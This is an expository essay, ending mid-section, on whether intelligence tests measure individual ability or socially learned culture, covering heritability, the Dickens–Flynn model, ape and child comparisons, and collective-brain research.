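The economist William Dickens (2008) notes in *What is g?* that most studies find no significant correlation between the ability of adopted people and that of their adoptive families by late adolescence or adulthood. But identical twins who grow up in separate homes have very similar IQs. These findings are evidence against the view that intelligence tests mostly measure what other people have taught the test taker, because in that case children who grow up in the same home should end up with similar scores whether or not they are related.

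According to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (2026), twin and sibling studies put the heritability of general intelligence at about 0.6 to 0.8. These findings are the best reason to think that an IQ score measures something about the individual, since the tests must be detecting something that people bring with them. But high heritability doesn't mean that what the tests detect exists independently of teaching.

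### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is statistically associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.80 and those of fraternal twins at 0.50, the extra half of the genes adds 0.30, so all the genes account for twice that, or 0.60. *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology* explains that this method relies on the equal environments assumption, which is that identical twins aren't treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

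IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 15², or 225. Suppose genetic differences account for 135 of this and environmental differences for the other 90.

heritability = 135 / (135 + 90) = 0.60

If a government makes its schools much more alike and the variance due to environment falls to 45, heritability rises to 135 / 180, or 0.75, although nobody's genes have changed and children still learn as much from their teachers. Heritability, like norming, doesn't reflect what a whole population learns. If the government instead teaches every child something worth 10 points, all the scores rise by 10, but the variance stays at 225 and heritability stays at 0.60.

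Heritability also changes with age. *Longitudinal associations between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status are partially genetic* (2026) reports that the heritability of IQ may be as low as 20 per cent in early childhood and reach 80 per cent in late adulthood. This increase would be surprising if more social learning meant less genetic influence, because older people have had more time to be affected by different schools, jobs and friends.

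### Cultural load

If heritability showed how far a test measures ability apart from teaching, we would expect block patterns and other puzzles to be more heritable than vocabulary. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, found the reverse among adults. They needed a measure of how much each subtest depends on a particular culture, and they got it from translators. When publishers adapt a Wechsler test for another country, they have to change the questions that wouldn't work there. Kan and colleagues defined a subtest's cultural load as the average share of its items that publishers had changed across 13 countries:

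| Subtest | Items changed |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 35% |
| Information | 22% |
| Comprehension | 15% |
| Similarities | 9% |
| Arithmetic | 8% |
| Picture Completion | 3% |
| Picture Arrangement | 2% |
| Block Design | 1% |
| Coding, Digit Span, Object Assembly | 0% |

They then collected heritability estimates from 23 twin studies with 7,852 people. Among adults, cultural load correlated with heritability at 0.40 after adjustment for each subtest's reliability. Among children, the correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Cultural load correlated much more strongly with the share of a subtest's variation that g, the general factor, explains, at 0.82 in the children's tests and 0.83 in the adults'.

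One study in the collection followed the same twins from early childhood to young adulthood and found that verbal IQ started out less heritable than performance IQ but ended up more heritable. The heritability of verbal IQ rose from 0.46 to 0.84, while that of performance IQ, which comes mostly from puzzles and speed tests, rose from 0.64 to 0.74.

The link with heritability is weaker evidence than the link with g, because there are only 11 subtests and only four of the adult studies gave separate figures for each. But Kan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 42 other tests taken by 126 pairs of adult twins who had grown up apart. Vocabulary, spelling and arithmetic were again among the more heritable tests. *Brain asymmetry and its association with inattention and heritability during neurodevelopment* (2025) reports heritability of 61 per cent for crystallised ability and 34 per cent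 for fluid ability in 728 pairs of young American twins. Some of that gap could come from less reliable fluid tests, because twin studies count measurement error as environment.

### What investment theory predicted

According to investment theory, people use their fluid ability to acquire knowledge, and how much they acquire also depends on their opportunities. Suppose that fluid ability has a heritability of 0.70 and explains 64 per cent of the variation in vocabulary, while opportunities unrelated to genes explain the rest. The heritability of vocabulary would then be 0.64 × 0.70, or about 0.45. If everyone had the same opportunities, it could rise to 0.70. Under this theory, vocabulary can therefore be as heritable as fluid ability, but not more heritable.

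People's chances to learn words may differ less than their chances to practise puzzles, which would leave less environmental variation in vocabulary. Kan and colleagues doubt this because schools and school systems differ so much. Another possible explanation is that acquiring a vocabulary takes more reasoning than even the hardest puzzle. They object that nobody has shown how much reasoning it takes, and that this wouldn't explain why heritability rises with age. This second explanation may be stronger than they allow, since a vocabulary score reflects thousands of occasions on which a person worked out what a word meant, while a puzzle test samples less than an hour of reasoning.

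Kan and colleagues prefer an explanation based on gene–environment covariance, the tendency of people with a genetic advantage to end up in surroundings that add to it. A child who finds reading slightly easier reads more, gets into a harder class and later works with people who use long words. These surroundings mainly teach knowledge that society values, so they raise vocabulary more than speed at copying symbols. Identical twins tend to find similar surroundings, so the effects are counted as genetic in twin studies. The explanation also fits the rise in heritability with age, because adults have more control over their surroundings than children do. The data are consistent with it but, as Kan and colleagues acknowledge, cannot show that it is better than the alternatives.

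### The Dickens–Flynn model

Dickens and James Flynn had already worked out the mathematics of this feedback to solve a different problem. If environment explains 25 per cent of the variation in IQ and is unrelated to genes, an environment that is one standard deviation better raises IQ by only half a standard deviation (√0.25). The Dutch conscripts gained 21 points, or 1.4 standard deviations. The average conscript of 1982 would therefore have needed an environment 2.8 standard deviations above the 1952 average, better than 99.7 per cent of the earlier conscripts had. Such a large improvement in environment is very hard to believe, yet the gain was too fast to be genetic.

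In *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, Flynn and Dickens (2001) argue that the mistake is to assume that genes and environment are unrelated. Their model has two parts:

ability now = effect of genes + effect of environment now

environment now = effect of earlier ability + outside influences

Suppose each extra point of ability leads a person into surroundings that add 0.6 points in the next round. Someone whose genes directly add 3 points starts 3 points above average. In the next round, the genes still add 3 points and the better surroundings add 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, for a total of 4.8. Over further rounds, the total approaches 3 / (1 − 0.6), or 7.5. A twin study would count all 7.5 points as genetic, although 4.5 of them came through books, classes and other people.

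An outside influence that lasts, such as a permanently better school, would be multiplied in the same way. But if a tutor adds 3 points in one round and then leaves, the benefit shrinks to 1.8 points in the next round and soon disappears. In the model, this is why children lose most of their gains from preschool programmes within a few years. The same fading would also explain why environment looks weak in twin studies, if most of the influences that differ between twins are temporary.

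Flynn and Dickens add a social multiplier for changes that affect everyone. Their example is basketball after television made it popular. A few players learn to shoot with either hand and others imitate them. Anyone who wants to stand out then has to learn to pass with either hand too, and that also spreads. In the same way, when average ability rises, people's friends, families and employers expect more of them. Suppose that each point on the population's average adds another 0.2 points to everyone's score in the next round, on top of the 0.6 from each person's own feedback:

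| Round | Genetic advantage worth 3 points | Tutor for one round, worth 3 points | Lasting improvement for everyone, worth 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| Eventually | 7.5 | 0 | 15.0 |

The figures are invented, but they show how a small improvement for everyone can raise the average by 15 points. Because everyone gains equally, heritability doesn't change. Flynn and Dickens calculate that plausible initial changes could produce gains of 20 points in one generation.

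### Feedback between many abilities

The 2001 model has only one ability, so it can't explain differences between subtests. Dickens (2007) extended it to several abilities with no common biological cause, again using basketball as his example. Height, speed and coordination start out unrelated in small children. Children who are tall, fast or coordinated are more likely to play, and playing improves their shooting, dribbling and passing together. By their teens, players will be better than non-players at all these skills, and a factor analysis will find a general basketball ability. The skills that matter most in the game will correlate most strongly with this general ability, because players practise them most and coaches select for them.

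If college and professional work affect mental skills in the same way, the skills most useful in those settings should have the strongest links to g. This fits Kan's finding that culturally loaded subtests are the closest to g. The heritability finding fits less neatly, because Dickens has to add an assumption that skills less typical of demanding work are more exposed to random outside influences. This is a guess, though he thinks it is likely because people use memory everywhere but rarely rotate imaginary objects outside specialised work.

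In the same model, if discrimination keeps a minority out of demanding schools and jobs, its members will score lower on every subtest, and the gaps will be largest on the subtests closest to g. Some researchers have cited this pattern as evidence that the gap between black and white Americans' average scores is largely genetic. Dickens proves that discrimination alone could produce it, so we can't tell from the pattern which explanation is right.

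The psychologist John Loehlin objected that the 2001 model leaves out memory. In his example, reported in Education Week (2002), a child learns to ride a bicycle at five and doesn't ride again until 20. Under the model, the 20-year-old would have to learn from scratch. Dickens replied that he had kept the model simple on purpose and that more detail would not change its overall behaviour much. Other critics argued that strong feedback should have made people's scores spread out as the average rose, which didn't happen. Dickens and Flynn answered that the spread need not grow unless the link between IQ and environment strengthens, and that the link hadn't strengthened much.

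Dickens himself produced a more damaging result when he and Eric Turkheimer tested whether environmental effects are temporary. They followed the differences between identical twins, which can't come from inherited genes, in data on older Swedish adults. At least 80 per cent of the environmental variation was permanent, and nearly all the rest was measurement error. In the 2008 talk, Dickens admitted that he needed a new model and suggested that young adults change surroundings often and then settle, so the luck of their last few moves affects them for life. People could still be matched to environments by ability, but the original explanation of why environment looks weak in adult twin studies can't be right as it stands.

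### How the spread of a practice changes heritability

The Dickens–Flynn model takes the effects of genes as given. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2020) argue that these effects depend on what a society has learned to do. One of their examples is malaria, which harms children's mental development. People who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, so where the disease is common, we would expect the gene to be associated with higher intelligence. Where people have eliminated malaria, that association should disappear, and the gene may even be harmful. A researcher working where malaria is common could report a gene for intelligence when the gene's only contribution was protection against malaria, which mosquito nets can also provide.

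To see what happens as mosquito nets spread, suppose that half the population has a gene that protects against malaria, and that malaria lowers everyone else's IQ by 10 points unless they have a net. Other genetic differences contribute 100 to the variance of IQ, and other environmental differences contribute 75.

| Who has a net | Average loss from malaria | Genetic variance | Other variance | Heritability |
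|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 points | 125 | 75 | 63% |
| Half, at random | 2.5 points | 106 | 88 | 55% |
| Everyone | None | 100 | 75 | 57% |

At first the nets reduce heritability, because IQ differences depend partly on who has one and the gene matters less. Once everyone has a net, heritability rises a little, because nets no longer account for any differences between people. Average IQ rises by 5 points, even though no gene has become more or less common.

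Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that studies of genes and behaviour systematically overstate heritability because they neglect how much culture shapes people's environments. They think the error is hard to notice because these studies sample a narrow range of societies. Behaviour geneticists can fairly reply that their definition already limits heritability to one population at one time. The estimate of 57 per cent is correct for the society in which everyone has a net, and is misleading only when someone applies it elsewhere. The malaria example shows that heritability can change, but it doesn't show how much heritability has changed in countries that have had little malaria or malnutrition for decades. The argument is still a good reason not to treat heritability as a fixed property of intelligence, as people often do.

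### Evidence from siblings' DNA

Twin studies infer genetic effects from family resemblance, but researchers can now also examine DNA directly. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait. A score could predict IQ even if the variants themselves don't affect it, for example because parents with certain variants also provide better-off homes. Comparing siblings removes this problem because, as *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* (2025) explains, siblings have the same parents, and which variants each of them inherits is essentially random.

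Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports a study by Tobias Wolfram and colleagues of 4,642 pairs of siblings from a British database and 736 from an American one. The polygenic score's effect on mental ability was about 88 per cent as large between siblings as in the population, so most of what the score predicts does not come from differences between families. The score belongs to a commercial product, and the researchers have not fully disclosed how they built it.

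*Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026) found 26 variants associated with school achievement in Norwegian data, but only one remained after the researchers adjusted for the parents' genes. This drop is weak evidence against genetic effects on achievement, because the adjustment makes each estimate much less precise and many real effects no longer pass the statistical threshold. The number of variants for height also fell, from 98 to 5, even though genes clearly affect height.

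The two kinds of evidence also give very different estimates. Common DNA variants account for only about 19% of the variation in intelligence in the largest study so far, while twin studies attribute 60 to 80% to genes. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* (2025) covers the dispute over whether this gap exists because DNA studies miss many rare variants or because twin studies exaggerate the effects of genes. Many sibling comparisons have a different weakness: they assume that one sibling's genes don't affect the other sibling. Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect genetic effects of siblings*, extended these methods so that researchers can estimate such effects instead of assuming there are none.

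Even a perfect sibling study would not separate ability from social learning. Researchers call the effect of a person's own genes "direct", but it includes everything those genes lead to. If one sister's genes make reading easier for her, and her parents buy her more books as a result, the vocabulary she learns from those books is part of the direct effect. The sibling results are good evidence against the idea that IQ reflects only family background, but they are compatible with the feedback that Dickens and Flynn describe.

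### Heritability and ability in isolation

Heritability shows that tests detect differences between individuals that come partly from their genes. Two children in the same home and school can score differently because one learns or reasons more easily. But we can't tell from these studies how either child would do without other people, because every twin and sibling in them grew up with teaching.

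Vocabulary is the clearest case. It is among the most heritable subtests because, in a society where other people constantly supply words, people differ genetically in how many they pick up and how readily they find more. If everyone grew up without hearing or seeing any language, they would all score zero whatever their genes, and there would be no variation for genes to explain.

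## Apes and toddlers on the same test battery

Everyone in the twin and sibling studies grew up with teaching, so some psychologists have compared young children with apes to see how much of the human advantage appears early. If children who have absorbed little culture already beat apes at every kind of problem, humans probably have a general advantage that teaching doesn't explain. If they beat apes mainly at learning from others, much of the adult advantage probably comes from what people learn later.

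### Sixteen tasks for three species

The best-known comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), tested two hypotheses. The general intelligence hypothesis is that the human brain, about three times as large as an ape's, makes people better at all kinds of remembering, learning and planning. If so, children should beat apes by about the same margin on all tasks. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and understanding their minds, and that children use these skills to absorb what their group knows. If so, there should be an early age at which children handle objects no better than apes but are already much better at dealing with people.

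The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant worked alone with an experimenter for three to five hours over several days. The battery had ten physical tasks on space, quantities and causes, and six social tasks on social learning, communication and "theory of mind" (understanding what others see and intend).

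In one physical task, participants had to locate a reward by the noise it made. Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills* describes a social task in which food was stuck inside a tube. The children watched the experimenter get it out and did the same, while most of the apes bit, scratched and pounded the tube.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
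|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children scored twice as high on the social ones. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this pattern. But both results depend heavily on a few trials. Each overall score is the average of three scales, and the children led the chimpanzees by 76 points on social learning, 15 on communication and 25 on theory of mind. The social learning scale had only three trials but accounts for about two-thirds of the social gap.

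Chimpanzees and children tied on causes only because of a single trial, in which they had to use a stick to pull in a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. On the other three tasks in that scale, children averaged 80 per cent and chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That advantage would be broader than the one the cultural intelligence hypothesis claims, but narrower than general intelligence.

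Results from other animals also make the tie less informative. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result. Apes, monkeys and ravens may be equally good at such problems. Or the battery may be too coarse to detect a difference between baboons and chimpanzees, in which case it may also miss a general difference between chimpanzees and children.

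### Objections to the comparison

People designed and gave the tests, which could have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes do better with a partner of their own species. They also recorded how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness was unrelated to social scores in all three species. So the apes were probably not too nervous to show what they could do, but an ape that is relaxed with a person may still not understand what that person's pointing means.

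In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) list nine comparisons of apes with children, including Herrmann's, and argue that every one mixes up species with upbringing. The apes lived in institutions, and most had little early experience of people pointing at things, handing them over and asking for them back, whereas the children's families did this every day. Leavens and colleagues compare the studies to early American intelligence testing, in which immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. The psychologist Carl Brigham concluded that the newer arrivals came from less intelligent peoples, and later admitted that this was unfounded.

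Their best evidence comes from apes raised among humans. An earlier study had found that children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But two of its eight apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings and did about as well as the children. Two animals are too few to establish much, but Leavens and colleagues also report that nearly every ape raised in a home or taught a language points to show people things, which some researchers had thought only humans do.

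Small differences in procedure can matter too. In another of the nine studies, about half of the infants pointed at an out-of-reach toy less than two metres away, while every ape walked up to food six metres away before gesturing. When Leavens's team put food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the infants, about half of the chimpanzees signalled from where they were.

Leavens and colleagues also object that apes are tested in cages. This is a less convincing explanation of Herrmann's results, because a cage should also lower scores on the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did about as well as the children. The objection about upbringing fits the results better, because inexperience with human gestures would lower scores only on the social tasks, as Herrmann found.

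The difference in age could also contribute to that pattern. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reviews studies in which older chimpanzees did better than younger ones on most of the physical tasks but worse at following a person's gaze and noticing whether someone was paying attention. If this holds across the ages that Herrmann tested, comparing toddlers with older apes would understate the children's advantage on physical tasks and exaggerate their advantage on social ones.

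The evidence on whether upbringing affects chimpanzees' performance is mixed. According to Schubiger and colleagues, chimpanzees raised by their mothers and those raised in nurseries did about equally well on 13 of the battery's tasks. But in another study, infant chimpanzees in a nursery with extra care did better at cooperating and sharing attention than those in a standard nursery. Neither study compared apes with children raised in the same way.

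Apart from these problems, the children had already learned from their culture. Herrmann and colleagues chose two-and-a-half-year-olds because they were years away from reading and school, but they had been talking for about a year. By that age, adults have shown a child how to use spoons, zips and toys, and have usually been pleased when the child copied them. A child who watches a stranger empty a tube and then does the same may be using an evolved skill, a habit learned at home or both. The experiment shows that humans have this advantage before they start school, but it doesn't show that they would have it without parents.

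### Remembering numerals

Chimpanzees have also seemed to beat adult humans at a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes six chimpanzees at Kyoto University that had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version of the task, five numerals appeared in random places and white squares soon covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Touching them at random would succeed once in 120 attempts.

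Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, performed best. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, he was right on about 79 per cent of trials. None of the nine university students scored nearly as high. The students did worse as the display time got shorter, while Ayumu did equally well at 210 and 650 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have better working memory for numerals than human adults.

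But Ayumu had practised for many sessions before the researchers measured his performance, and the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people who became as accurate as Ayumu on the task. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. Samples this small are enough to refute the claim that humans can't do this. Ayumu was also the best of the young chimpanzees, and his mother, Ai, scored below the average student, so the original data were not good evidence about chimpanzees in general.

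Practice is difficult to equalise even when researchers try. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023), the same six chimpanzees learned to order numerals up to 19, and one of them, Pal, reached 100 per cent accuracy. Ai and Ayumu came to the testing booth on 630 days. The researchers compared the chimpanzees with six people whom they deliberately did not train on the task, but who had used numerals since childhood. Giving the people the same number of sessions, or the same 630 days, would not have made the two species equally experienced.

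### Building on one another's solutions

Most of what people can do that apes can't, such as doing algebra or building a bridge, depends on cumulative culture, the knowledge that generations build up beyond what one person could work out. A battery of short individual tasks can't show how this knowledge builds up. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues tried to observe the process on a small scale by giving groups of animals and groups of children a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got larger and more attractive stickers at each stage.

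Four groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours each. Of the 33 chimpanzees, one reached the third stage and four more reached the second. In four other groups, the researchers trained a female to solve all three stages, but her companions did not do much better. Two capuchin monkeys reached the second stage in 53 hours and none reached the third. Among 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the third stage within two and a half hours.

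The children treated the box as something to do together. They told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied one another and gave away stickers they had won, 215 times in all. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. The children who got furthest had also received the most help:

| Stage reached | Children | Were taught by another child | Mostly copied others' actions | Were given stickers | Had none of these |
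|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues conclude that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity, which the other species lack or have only in a weak form. They found no support for several other explanations, such as dominant animals keeping the rest away from the box or theft making it pointless to solve.

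The link between help and success is less clear than the researchers suggest, because a keen or popular child could easily spend more time at the box, and so receive more instructions, get more stickers and solve more stages. The researchers think such a third factor is unlikely to explain the link, since teaching and gifts come from someone other than the learner. They also watched children only in groups, so they couldn't tell whether a child would have reached the third stage alone. One of them later worked on *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, which is subtitled "case not closed". Children who go to nursery are also used to buttons, dials and being told what to press, so the box may have been more familiar to them.

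In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the researcher Horner says that if cumulative culture exists in other species, it must be extremely rare, but that these data don't prove it is totally absent in chimpanzees. Two experiments from 2024 partly support this, because they suggest that other animals can learn from each other what they don't work out alone.

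*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. The researchers put a kind of vending machine in their enclosures. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female from each group to do it. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successful attempts.

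Chimpanzees that had watched more solutions also learned sooner, which is good evidence that they learned from each other. But the comparison with the first three months is imperfect, because the researchers moved the machine to the edge of the enclosure for the second phase and handed out the rewards themselves, and every group in that phase had a trained female. The statistical analysis estimated that between 18.5 and 100 per cent of the learning was social. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the technique or learned something simpler, such as which objects mattered. There are also skills that chimpanzees don't learn by watching. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, a study of four animals at the same sanctuary, reports that demonstrations were not enough for them to learn this skill.

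In the other experiment, reported in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for a total of 36 or 72 hours, and none opened one. The demonstrators learned only because the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without getting that extra reward.

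All five bees had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, which brought the first step closer to the sugar. So they may have learned by following closely behind another bee, without needing to understand or deliberately imitate what it was doing.

Human trainers supplied the solution in both experiments, so neither shows that chimpanzees or bees build up knowledge without human help. But they do show that testing an isolated animal can be misleading about its ability, because a bee that has foraged with a skilled companion can pass a test that its equally able sister fails. The same is true of people, although the knowledge they get from others has accumulated over many generations and in much larger groups.

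### No neutral upbringing

The obvious way to make a comparison between species fair would be to raise both in the same way. This would work if species and upbringing each added a fixed amount to a score, because the gap between children and chimpanzees would then be the same wherever they grew up. But suppose that the scores on some test came out like this:

| | Raised in a human home | Raised in an ape sanctuary |
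|---|---|---|
| Human child | 80 | 25 |
| Chimpanzee | 50 | 35 |

These figures are invented, since nobody could ethically raise children in an ape sanctuary. The child is 30 points ahead in one place and 10 points behind in the other, even though both species have the same upbringing in each comparison. There is no more reason to call one figure the real difference than the other. Averaging them doesn't help, because someone would have to decide how much each place should count.

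Under the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans are specially equipped to learn from people, so a home full of people should benefit a child much more than a chimpanzee. If the hypothesis is right, we should expect results of this kind. Herrmann and colleagues themselves think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

Raising young apes and children in isolation would remove culture, but it would also deprive them of the care and contact they need to develop normally, so any comparison would be between two kinds of damage. Raising an ape in a human home would also bias the comparison. A chimpanzee there gets practice at pointing and at human games but loses the chance to learn from other chimpanzees how to fish for termites.

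Comparing closely related species reduces the problem. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar zoo surroundings. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. The researchers suggest that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone. If so, social learning and general intelligence would have evolved together, and the two hypotheses that Herrmann tested would be less opposed than they seem. But the constant company of zoo life may suit the more sociable species better, which could explain some of the difference.

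Children and chimpanzees must still differ from birth, because an ape raised in a human home may learn to point, while a child in the same home learns to talk in sentences. But they differ in what they learn from the same teaching, and researchers could never have found that by testing apes or children who had been taught nothing.

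## Testing groups instead of individuals

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from one another. If so, testing people one at a time misses a good deal of what they can do. Some researchers have therefore studied how whole populations develop new ideas, and others have given small groups tests very similar to intelligence tests.

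### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that inventions come from populations more than from exceptional individuals. They call a population whose members learn from one another a collective brain, and think any one inventor matters to it about as little as any one neuron matters to a thought.

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that new ideas come from luck, small improvements and combinations of older ideas. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands, as we might expect if a discovery goes to whoever happens to encounter the ideas and experiences it requires. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on chosen examples, because nobody has studied a random sample of inventions.

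They think the rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact with each other, how accurately they copy and how much variety there is in what they try. Henrich had worked out how these interact in a mathematical model in 2004. Each learner copies the most skilled person in the previous generation. Learners typically fall short of that person by an amount α, but their results vary by an amount β, and a few learners do better than the person they copied. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

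change = β(0.577 + ln N) − α

If α is 3 and β is 1, a population of 5 loses about 0.8 units of skill per generation, while a population of 50 gains about 1.5. The break-even point is about 11 people. Better teaching helps by lowering α. Greater variety also helps, because it raises β, and the extra failures it produces don't matter when the next generation copies only the best result. Each additional person helps less than the last, since doubling the population adds only about 0.7 units per generation. If complicated skills are also harder to copy, α rises as skills improve, and progress stops at a level that depends on the size of the population.

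The model assumes that learners can tell who is best. In the Italian experiment on copying, people with low Raven's scores often couldn't, so real populations probably benefit less from their best members than the model implies.

Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the account but doesn't prove it. Pacific islands with larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. Large cities also produce more patents per person than small ones, but this may be partly because inventive people move to them.

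Muthukrishna and Henrich added their own test, using languages. A language is more efficient if its predictable words are short, because speakers then spend less time on words that carry little information. In 11 European languages, efficiency correlated at 0.83 with the logarithm of the number of speakers, and at 0.77 after they adjusted for how closely the languages are related. They rightly call the result preliminary, because the sample is small and comes from one continent.

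### What the collective gives back

The collective brain also makes its members better at solving problems, because each invention gives people ideas they can apply to other problems. Once people have the wheel, they can think of pulleys and mills. Something similar happens in chimpanzees. When researchers offered them honey in a drilled log, those from communities that use dipping sticks made sticks to reach it. Those from other communities failed, and some threw away a stick that the researchers had already put in the hole.

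Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude that IQ measures a person's access to the population's stock of know-how, or at least to the part useful in modern schools and offices. Some of their evidence comes from the Tsimane in Bolivia. In villages with schools, older children did much better on the tests, and age accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in children's scores. In villages without schools, age accounted for less than 1 per cent. They infer that school, not growing up, raises scores during childhood.

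Villages with schools may differ from those without in other ways. Unschooled children may also keep developing even where the line on the graph is flat, since the tests may not measure what they are learning, just as the tests would not measure a Kunene child's skill at herding.

The claim about IQ also seems too strong. Like Robert Shour's proposal about a society's stock of solved problems, it doesn't explain why scores fell in Norway. Access to know-how also can't easily explain why siblings with the same parents and schools differ in ways their DNA partly predicts. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that genes and nutrition may contribute to differences within a population, but say their effects are hard to separate from those of differences in whom people learn from.

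### Learning from five people or from one

Experiments can test the effect of group size more directly. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one that Muthukrishna and others published in 2014. Participants used unfamiliar image-editing software to recreate a picture, then passed on what they had learned to the next "generation" of participants. Some learners could learn from five people in the previous generation, and others from only one.

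Over ten generations, people who could learn from five others became steadily better at the task, while those who could learn from only one did not improve. By the last generation, everyone in the first condition outperformed everyone in the second. Participants copied mostly from the most successful person available, but also from the next best.

A second experiment started with experts at tying complicated knots. Skill declined over the generations in both conditions, but it fell faster and further when each learner had only one person to copy. The model predicts a similar loss on a larger scale when a population shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours.

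The participants in the two conditions were presumably about equally able, and their results differed because of how many people they could learn from. An intelligence test given to someone in the last generation would not have shown this. But having more people to learn from makes little difference when a task is easy enough to copy perfectly or to work out alone.

Groups sometimes do better when their members have less contact. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which groups of six tried to discover chemical compounds in a simulation, with three levels of discovery that built on each other. Groups that worked in three pairs and swapped partners twice reached higher levels than groups in which all six people worked together throughout.

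This is probably because when everyone sees the first success, they all build on it and nobody explores the alternatives. Separate pairs make different discoveries, which they can combine when they swap partners. The same trade-off between building on a success and exploring alternatives matters for groups of AI agents.

Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there must be a best amount of connection, but they think human societies are still below it because real social networks are much sparser than those in laboratories. That may be true of people's acquaintances, but it is harder to judge for a society in which millions of people read the same few websites.

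### A general factor for groups

Those experiments compared ways of connecting people on a single task. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are better than others at tasks in general. If they are, a factor analysis of group scores should produce a general factor, as it does for individuals. The researchers called this factor c, for collective intelligence.

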